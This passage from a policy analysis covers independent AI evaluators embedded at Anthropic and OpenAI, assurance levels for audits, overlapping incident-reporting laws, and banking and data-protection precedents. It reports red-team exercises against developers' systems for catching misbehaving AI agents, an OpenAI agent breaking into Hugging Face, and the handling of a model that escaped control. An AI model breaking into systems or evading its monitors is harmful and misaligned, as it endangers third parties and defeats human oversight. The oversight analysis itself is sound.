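METR is different because it takes no payment for its evaluations. Donors fund it, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work at the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six members have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture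 of the models.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture mainly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share such details when a risk assessment requires them. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

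Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, according to NDTV, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

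OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. These terms look better than the ones OpenAI set in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for what it published about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. But assessors may have no right to follow a worrying lead outside the agreed scope.

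Evaluators with inside access have found weaknesses that a test of the finished model would probably miss. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises in which METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems a developer uses to catch its own AI agents misbehaving. They found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October.

METR has also publicly criticised a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied too much on a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access later in the year. That is encouraging, but no law requires Anthropic to do the same after the next critical report, or a less cooperative developer to give any outside evaluator access.

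The same few organisations also now hold secrets from competing companies. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator inside both OpenAI and Anthropic is an obvious target.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the work began well before the embedding programme and was separate from it. The assessment is therefore more a test of the value of access than of the new publication terms.

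METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw training data, computing records and results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

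An outsider could not have worked this out from public models, because the analysis included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

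Expertise mattered as well as access. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor. A less experienced auditor might have presented the figure as a main finding.

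The assessment was also relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's report may have influenced the timing, though Anthropic had already been planning to publish its own analysis.

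The public, however, can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Infobae reports that METR warned readers they must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

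His argument is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials demand the full version of an IVO's report. The officials could then judge whether METR's successors had reached a sound conclusion and whether the company had used redactions to hide anything embarrassing.

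### Four levels of assurance

An audit's findings are hard to interpret without knowing how much the auditor could see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, and that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. A higher level means that the auditor takes less on trust, so its conclusion deserves more confidence, but it doesn't mean that the developer is safer.

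| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Estimated cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks, mostly from outside, with a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | One evaluation organisation or small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on systems and company practices, with gray-box access and interviews across departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Accredited evaluators with specialist subcontractors |
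| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, under a body that sees their full reports |
| AAL-4, very high | Assumes the company may be lying, and checks hardware, records and sites without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

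Brundage and colleagues give example conclusions that show how much the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. To support that claim, the auditor would need reliable accounts of how the company used all its computing power.

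In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were very unsure about both. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

METR's recent work at Anthropic appears close to AAL-2, since it took months and combined internal records with interviews. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic keeps some subjects off limits and no public body receives METR's unredacted findings. Most other embedded evaluators probably belong at AAL-1 for now.

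In theory, an IVO could go further, because it would assess the company continuously and the regulator could read its full reports and check its work. Whether it reached AAL-3 would depend on how broadly the Under Secretary and the courts interpreted the IVO's right to "reasonably necessary" information, and on still-immature tools for tracking computing power. The private bodies in Ball's plan might offer any of the first three levels, because each body would set its own standards.

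The cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since several million dollars a year is well under 1% of what a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends on AI. But there are too few people who understand frontier models and have no stake in a company that makes them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of developers work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, because otherwise too few experts might be left.

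Government inspectors with a right of access to weights, staff and premises have the strongest legal basis for AAL-3, but no government yet has enough specialists to audit several companies at once at this level. A government would probably have to be involved in AAL-4, because private firms lack the authority to conduct surprise inspections or access national security information. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China, in which case the teams may have to include inspectors from more than one jurisdiction.

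## Overlapping authority over one model

Several authorities can claim jurisdiction over the same model, because a developer has its offices in one place and its customers in many. How well this overlap works depends on whether the authorities' rules cover the same events and whether they share their findings. The theft of a model's weights is a good test case, because it is one of the worst things that can happen to a developer.

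### A theft in San Francisco

Suppose a developer in San Francisco learns that someone has stolen the weights of a model it sells worldwide. The developer is above every size threshold and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Nobody has been hurt yet, but the thief can now run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards.

| Authority | Must the developer report the theft itself? | Deadline once the duty applies | Status |
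|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days | In force |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | No, same condition | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | No, same condition | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Office | Yes, under the Code, if the breach is serious | 5 days | In force; the Code is voluntary |
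| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Article 32 has no specific rule on theft | None in Article 32 | In force, but no fines before 2027 |
| Under Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act) | Yes | 72 hours | Bill only |

The three state laws are less strict than they look. In the texts from the California Legislature, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, stealing a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, the theft doesn't meet the laws' property-damage threshold, because the damage has to come from something the model does, such as a cyberattack.

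All three laws also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft doesn't become one until somebody is hurt. A developer that knew a terrorist group had its weights might therefore have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

California could still hear about the theft from a whistleblower or a member of the public. And if the developer's published framework promises to tell the authorities about stolen weights, breaking that promise violates state law.

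Suppose that a month later someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and investigators trace the attack to the stolen weights. If this happened in 2027, the developer would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. But the developer might never learn that its model was involved, because the thief would be running it on computers the developer can't monitor.

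In the engrossed text of the Illinois law, the start date of 1 January 2028 applies only to the framework and audit duties, though the law firm Cooley gives that date for the whole law.

European rules are broader but depend partly on the Code, which is voluntary. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, sets out the reporting deadlines for signatories: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and ten days for a death. A developer that lacks some facts must report what it knows and record what is missing.

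The AI Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but its definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, and doesn't mention stolen weights. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that has caused no such harm. Even signatories have some room for interpretation, because the Code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

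South Korea's AI Basic Act would apply if the model also met the Korean criteria, but Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

Older laws may add to the list. If the thief also took Europeans' personal data, the developer would normally have 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors.

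### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has no condition about death or injury, so the developer would have to report the theft itself to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. If the theft posed an imminent risk to life, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

If the bill's preemption clause overrode the three state laws, as Rep. Trahan's office intends, the developer would report the theft to the federal government and the EU, and states that opted in would get their information from the federal government. Trahan's November proposal to keep "more protective" state laws might make little difference here, because a state duty to report that begins only after an injury protects people less than one that begins with the theft.

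Another federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026), would also cover events that failed to cause serious harm only through luck, for example because a user lacked the skill or intent to do damage. If Congress passed both bills without coordinating them, the developer could have to file two federal reports on the same theft.

### The cost of duplicated audits

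No frontier developer has yet had to pay for two compulsory audits of the same model, because Illinois is the only state that requires audits and they don't begin until 2028. The duplication so far is mostly paperwork, and there is less of it than you would expect from the number of laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by New York and California as identical. The deadlines for incident reports differ, but a developer can meet them all by working to the shortest.

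Audits could multiply if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left the Illinois law in place. A very large developer might then need an Illinois audit, a federal compliance audit and at least two federal assessments a year, and the AI Office could also evaluate its models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more. Five at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year, or about 0.15% of annual AI spending for a company at the bill's top-tier threshold of $10 billion over three years. This rough calculation leaves out the time of the company's own staff.

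Industry groups have published much larger figures, such as the CCIA's $600 billion, but those cover AI law in general and don't measure this cost.

Cybersecurity offers better evidence that duplication can become excessive. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Congress had passed a law in 2022 to create a common reporting duty for critical infrastructure, but four years later the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the incidents companies must report under it still had no settled definition.

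Experts' time is probably the scarcest resource. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They recommend Britain's recruitment methods, which included sending recruiters to California and paying well above normal government rates. If all the authorities follow this advice, they will bid against each other and the developers for the same few hundred people.

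Each extra audit also creates a legal risk for the company. The law firm Cooley warns clients that regulators may use an audit report to guide their investigations, and that the report may become evidence in lawsuits. A developer that expects five authorities to read its auditor's report has more reason to redact it heavily or to hire an auditor who writes cautiously.

### Why several inspectors may catch more

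Suppose each of three inspectors has a 60% chance of finding a flaw. If their chances are independent, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of them finds it. For a flaw that could lead to a catastrophe, raising the chance of detection from 60% to 94% would easily be worth a few million dollars.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the value of a second authority that can act on its own judgement. China grounded the aircraft the day after its second crash, in March 2019, and European regulators followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft and knew it best, grounded it a day after that. The authority closest to a company may have the best information but also the most reason to defend its own earlier decisions.

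The benefit of having several inspectors depends on their independence. Three state offices that read the same published framework will all miss whatever the company left out. An inspector in Brussels who runs different tests on the model, or an auditor who interviews different staff, adds much more. So the case for several inspectors is strong for testing models and judging a company's controls, but weak for collecting the same documents.

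### Orders that conflict

A company faces a real conflict when obeying one authority means disobeying another. Frontier AI developers came close to this in September 2026, when the Trump administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models. If the European Commission had used its new powers to demand Claude Mythos 5.1 that month, Anthropic might have had to either defy the administration or risk a European fine. The Commission isn't known to have made such a demand.

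A theft could produce the same kind of conflict. American investigators might want the developer to keep quiet while they traced the thief, but the Code would require it to tell the AI Office within five days. The SEC's 2023 rule lets a company delay public disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but that exception can't excuse the company from its European duty to report.

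California's law doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. A confidentiality clause in a Pentagon contract might excuse a developer from telling California about an incident, even though Congress had never voted to displace state law. New York's list of exceptions doesn't include one for federal contracts.

Accounting firms have already faced this kind of conflict. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting networks for refusing to hand over their working papers on Chinese companies listed in the United States. The firms said Chinese secrecy law forbade it. In 2014 an administrative judge ordered a six-month ban for four of them, which didn't take effect while they appealed. Those four settled for $500,000 each in 2015, by which time the investigations that needed the papers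 had been delayed for years.

### Gaps between authorities

The theft shows that overlapping authority can still leave gaps. Three states claim authority over the stolen model, and each has a law that mentions stolen weights, but none of them would necessarily hear about the theft. When legislators copy a neighbour's definition, they also copy its omissions, so overlapping laws can share the same gap.

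The summer's incidents also showed that a developer can be slow to give its own account. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the FRONTIER Act, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and the public heard from OpenAI five days after it heard from Hugging Face.

The commentary describes a possible gap in the American response to a model that has escaped control. The cybersecurity agency CISA would handle defence, the FBI would investigate, and the Pentagon might get involved if the incident were serious enough. The FRONTIER Act would leave emergency restrictions on the model to the Commerce Department, but it doesn't specify how these agencies would work together. They would have to agree on that before an emergency, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage while they settle who is in charge.

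The bill's warning system is also narrower than its emergency power. Only assessors of very large developers, of which there are roughly five by the commentary's count, would have to refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary. The Under Secretary would review incident reports from smaller frontier developers but would have no duty to pass on an alarming one. The bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power to find out what a report left out.

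It is harder to prove that an authority relaxes because it assumes another is watching, since officials seldom admit it. The best-known example of the danger is the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators closed in 1991 after a vast fraud. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main banking companies were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. For years, two accounting firms audited different parts of the bank. Several authorities supervised parts of BCCI, but none had a clear view of the whole.

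### Choosing where to base or release

BCCI's structure also let it avoid strong supervision by any one country. AI developers could try something similar by moving their headquarters, training abroad, or withholding a model from places with demanding rules.

There is little evidence so far that frontier developers relocate because of safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI, which opposed California's SB 1047, warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed it, so nobody could test the prediction. More than a year after he signed the milder SB 53, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California.

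Moving would also achieve less than it seems, because New York and EU laws apply to any developer with customers there. A company that left San Francisco for Texas would have to give up those customers to escape the rules, and it would lose access to the world's largest pool of AI engineers.

Choosing where to release a model is much easier. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, and outsiders had only the company's own account of its motives. Still, this shows that a large developer will sometimes withhold a model from a rich market, at least for a while.

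A delay can protect Europeans if the developer uses the time to fix the model. It can also leave the AI Office with less information about the newest models than authorities elsewhere have.

### What governments can't easily share

Many of these problems would be less serious if one authority could pass its evidence to the others, but the evidence that makes an audit worthwhile is also the hardest to share.

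| What an auditor needs | Why | What may stop one government from passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To test the model without its safeguards and study its internal workings | Export controls; every extra copy is another target for thieves |
| Internal models | To see what the company can do before the public finds out | Trade secrets; a host authority may have no right to see an unreleased model |
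| Security arrangements | To judge how hard a theft would be | The details would help a thief, and the best information about attackers is often classified |
| Incident records | To learn how the company's controls failed | Limits in reporting laws, customers' privacy and police investigations |

Trade secrecy hinders information sharing even between friendly governments. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety before they forward an incident report, even to their own governments. Their sharing clauses also don't cover the quarterly summaries of risks from internal models, which might be the most useful warnings.

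Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them. The article, which protects trade secrets and source code, covers information that developers send under the Code. The Code's drafters urged the AI Office to use its unusual access to company information as a basis for closer work with other jurisdictions. Even with an arrangement, California couldn't use its own sharing clause to send information back, because the clause names no foreign regulator.

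Classified results, such as those from the cyber benchmarks under President Trump's June order, are harder to share. A European official might learn that a model had passed but not what the test was. Governments that exchange intelligence also usually forbid the recipient from passing it to a third country without permission. Britain might therefore learn of a danger from American sources but be unable to warn the AI Office.

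Export controls can prevent inspection even when the inspector travels to the company. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. If the government put a model's weights or source code under such controls, a European inspector might need an American licence to examine them at the developer's office. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 to control exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Export controls nevertheless contributed to the withdrawal of an Anthropic model this year.

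Some of these barriers are justified. If five governments each held a copy of a frontier model's weights, a thief would need to steal from only the least secure of them. Inspectors can reduce the risk of theft by testing the model on the developer's premises or in a secure facility, as the Commission plans to do, but they then depend on whoever controls the building and the equipment.

### Which governments saw restricted models in 2026

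In practice, access in 2026 depended more on relations with Washington and the developers than on legal rights.

The United States had the most secure position, because its officials had voluntary agreements with developers and could influence who else got access to a model. Britain tested Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, although it had no legal right to them, but it couldn't review Mythos 5.1 until the White House relented in October. The EU had the strongest legal powers of any host authority but started testing later than Britain. Its officials were asking for access to Mythos in May, and its cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September.

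The institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea get early access only if the developer chooses to give it. Chinese officials have no comparable arrangement with OpenAI or Anthropic.

This inequality affects safety as well as prestige. A government that sees a model early can warn its hospitals and banks about weaknesses the model might find, while other governments learn about them after release, when attackers may have the same tool. A government without access is also less willing to trust another's tests, since it can't check even a sample of the results.

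### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

The closest precedent is a dispute over company accounts. After the collapse of Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. Chinese companies sold shares in New York, but the Chinese government would not let American inspectors freely examine their auditors' papers because it said the papers could contain state secrets. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents for investigations did not allow the inspections the PCAOB wanted.

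The dispute became urgent in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. More than 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

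In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers without redactions, keep the information it needed, and interview the firms' staff. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. That December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

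The inspection results, published in May 2023, revealed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits examined. The inspectors had picked riskier audits, so the rate doesn't describe Chinese auditing as a whole. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million. The largest penalties went to two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

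For AI the roles would be partly reversed. The United States would be the home authority with secrets to protect, and the EU would be the host demanding evidence. The EU could make a similar threat, because American developers want European customers much as Chinese companies wanted American investors. It could also ask to inspect the private firms that audit the developers, as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. It could then check whether an audit was sound without every government getting a copy of the weights.

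But a frontier model is more sensitive than a set of accounts. The Americans could read Chinese working papers without being able to run the companies, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model. Washington would probably insist on tighter limits than Beijing accepted, and the EU would have to decide whether an inspection under those limits was still worthwhile. Delay is also a problem, because the PCAOB needed 20 years and a credible threat of expulsion to get full access, and frontier developers replace their models several times a year.

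## Dividing work between home and host authorities

Governments can avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance who will examine a company and what the others may still do themselves. Regulators in other industries have tried at least four ways to divide the work. Bank supervisors rely on a bank's home authority, but a host authority can shut out a bank whose supervision it doesn't trust. European data protection regulators let one authority lead each case, but can outvote it. Aviation authorities accept each other's certificates after rechecking the parts that worry them. Medical device regulators in five countries use the same audit report, and each decides for itself how to respond.

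Nobody designed these arrangements for products that change every few weeks, and most have failed badly at least once. The changes made after those failures are often more useful for AI than the original rules.

### Home supervision with host safeguards

In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, agreed how to divide the supervision of banks that operate abroad, in an agreement known as the Concordat. The committee's revised version, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), has two basic rules: no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision, and the supervision should be adequate.

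The home authority supervises the whole banking group, wherever it does business, which is called consolidated supervision. The host authority supervises the offices and subsidiaries in its own territory as individual institutions. If a German bank opens a branch in London, German supervisors have the main responsibility for its solvency, because a branch is legally part of the parent bank. British supervisors initially have the main responsibility for its liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time), because they know the local money market. If the bank sets up a British subsidiary instead, the two authorities share responsibility for solvency.

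Under the Concordat, each authority should tell the other at once about serious problems. A host authority that considers the home authority's supervision inadequate can impose conditions on the bank or, if its own law allows, forbid it to operate. But the Concordat was only guidance, and a host authority was free not to act on its doubts.

BCCI, the bank that regulators closed in 1991, escaped adequate supervision. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, explains how each supervisor could treat another as responsible. Luxembourg didn't supervise the group because BCCI did no banking there, the Cayman Islands didn't regulate the banks they licensed, and the Bank of England treated BCCI as a foreign bank.

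Supervisors had tried to close the gap before the collapse. In 1988 authorities from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a "college" to coordinate their supervision of BCCI, and others joined later. But supervisors still kept bad news from each other. In early 1990 BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England they had found evidence of fraud. The Bank looked for ways to keep BCCI open and withheld information that the US Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. It also let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, which then kept the records from British and American investigators.

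The Senate investigators credit a Manhattan prosecutor, rather than any bank supervisor, with prompting the closure. A British inquiry was less critical of the Bank of England. The government told Parliament that Lord Justice Bingham had found no bad faith or cover-up, though he found the Bank's supervision deficient in some respects (Hansard, 1992).

A year after the collapse, the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) turned the main principles of the Concordat into conditions for entering a country:

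- The bank has a home authority that can supervise the whole group.
- Both the home and the host authority consent before the bank opens an office abroad.
- The home authority can gather information from the bank's foreign offices, by inspecting them if necessary.
- If any of these conditions is missing, the host authority can restrict the bank or keep it out.

A host authority therefore has to assess the home authority's legal powers, its practices and the two authorities' past dealings. If the host isn't satisfied, and the home authority isn't working to improve, the host should refuse the bank entry or supervise its local business as though it stood alone. Congress wrote a similar test into American law in 1991, requiring a foreign bank that applies to operate in the United States to be subject to comprehensive, consolidated supervision at home (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1992).

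The standards did less to address secrecy between supervisors, which had caused much of the harm in BCCI's case. The Basel Committee concluded that it could not usefully write a minimum standard for sharing information and left authorities to settle this case by case. Even the four conditions proved hard to apply, and by the end of 1994 the Committee had set up a working group with supervisors from offshore financial centres to deal with the obstacles.

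Supervisory colleges have since become a standard way for supervisors to share what they know about a large bank. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), the home supervisor decides how the college works, chooses its members and circulates the papers. Members exchange views on the bank's main risks, preferably under a confidentiality agreement. A large college may have a small core group, because supervisors tend to share less as membership grows. Colleges don't usually make decisions, so each authority keeps its own legal powers.

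Supervisory colleges seem to help, though the evidence comes mostly from the supervisors themselves. The Open Risk Manual, a reference site on financial risk, summarises a Basel review in which home and host supervisors broadly agreed that colleges were improving. According to the same site, in 2015 the Basel Committee still listed information-sharing among three difficulties between home and host authorities.

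Consolidated supervision suits frontier AI well. The security of a model's weights, the use of internal models and the influence of the safety team concern the whole company, much as solvency concerns a whole bank. Local officials better understand how a hospital in their area uses the model. A supervisory college for OpenAI could have American, European and British officials at its core, with Japan, South Korea and others in a wider group. It would need confidentiality agreements, but no authority would have to give up a legal power to join.

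The United States has no home supervisor for AI developers, so an American developer would fail the 1992 test if a host authority applied it. The authority could then keep the developer's models out or supervise the company alone. Ledger Insights' *Comptroller sees crypto regulatory lessons in failure of BCCI Bank* reports a similar complaint from Michael Hsu, then the acting head of a US bank regulator. In his view, BCCI and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, both lacked a home regulator with a picture of the whole business.

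The EU has in effect chosen to supervise alone, which is harder with AI than with banks. A bank's foreign subsidiary has its own capital, managers and accounts, which the host authority can examine. But when someone in Europe uses a chatbot, their questions may go to a server in Oregon, and the people who decided that the model was safe may all work in San Francisco.

Caputo and colleagues propose a version of this design in which Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators. The banking standards suggest that an assurance could count as credible if the foreign regulator has the legal right to inspect the whole company, has used that right, and has a record of passing on bad news.

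Wills's case for bank-style supervision also favours the home authority. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should grant supervisors wide discretion only if supervision can achieve its aim and that aim matters more than the risks of the discretion. A host authority that can't send anyone into a developer's offices would struggle to show that its supervision could work.

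### One lead authority that the others can outvote

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one national regulator leads a cross-border case, but other regulators can get its decision changed. Since May 2018, a company that handles personal data across several member states has dealt mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main EU establishment, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If one of them raises a reasoned objection that the lead authority won't accept, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national regulators sit. The Board can then adopt a decision that binds the lead authority, by a two-thirds majority.

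The rule put Ireland in charge of supervising Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft, which all have their European headquarters there. By May 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had failed to resolve 98% of the 164 major cases it was leading, according to research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* adds that the Commission had produced only four draft decisions in three years.

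When Ireland did decide, the other regulators often thought it too lenient. *Majority of data watchdog's GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled, report finds* (Ní Aodha) reports the ICCL's finding that, over five years, the Board had overruled three-quarters of Irish decisions in EU cases and demanded tougher action. That rate covers few decisions. In January 2023 The Irish Times (2023) counted only six cases across Europe, out of more than 500, in which the Board had taken this step.

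Most Irish cases never reached a vote. Ireland closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution" instead of enforcement, according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023). The power to correct weak decisions by vote does little when the regulator never issues a decision.

A dispute over Meta's advertising shows how long the process can take. In 2021 Ireland drafted a decision that largely accepted Meta's legal basis for using people's data. Regulators from nine countries objected, and the Board overruled Ireland and ordered it to investigate further. Ireland sued to annul that order, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025, more than six years after the original complaints. RTÉ reports that the judges let the Board order new investigations where the lead authority's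 analysis has gaps.

Companies can now also prolong a case by challenging the Board's decision directly in court. After the Board intervened, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, having proposed at most €50 million in its draft decision. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that it had the right to do so. The lower court must now decide whether the Board was correct.

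The system has recently run more smoothly. In 2025 regulators registered 414 cross-border cases and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, 572 of which led to final decisions, according to the EDPB. The Board issued no binding decisions in disputes that year or the year before. Mondaq reports that the Board sees this as a sign of growing consensus. Lead authorities may also have learned to write drafts that the others will accept, in which case the possibility of a vote would still be influencing their decisions. Ireland no longer looks reluctant to impose fines. The Irish and French regulators imposed nearly 90% of the year's fines by value, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

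A new procedural law deals mainly with delay. It applies from 2 April 2027, as the EDPB (2026) notes in its annual report. Under the text that the Council of the European Union (2025) published, a disputed cross-border case will begin roughly as follows:

1. Within three months of confirming that it is in charge, the lead authority sends the others a summary of the facts, the legal issues and the planned scope of the investigation.
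2. The others have four weeks to comment, and the lead authority then has four weeks to answer. It can extend either period by two weeks.
3. An authority that still disagrees has a month to ask for help with the case or for a joint investigation.
4. If they cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority should ask the Board for an urgent binding decision.

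Regulators must also normally share new information within a week of getting it. The lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, plus up to 12 more in complex cases. The other regulators can therefore influence an investigation while it is still easy to widen. Under the old rules, they often didn't learn what the lead authority had left out until they read the draft decision.

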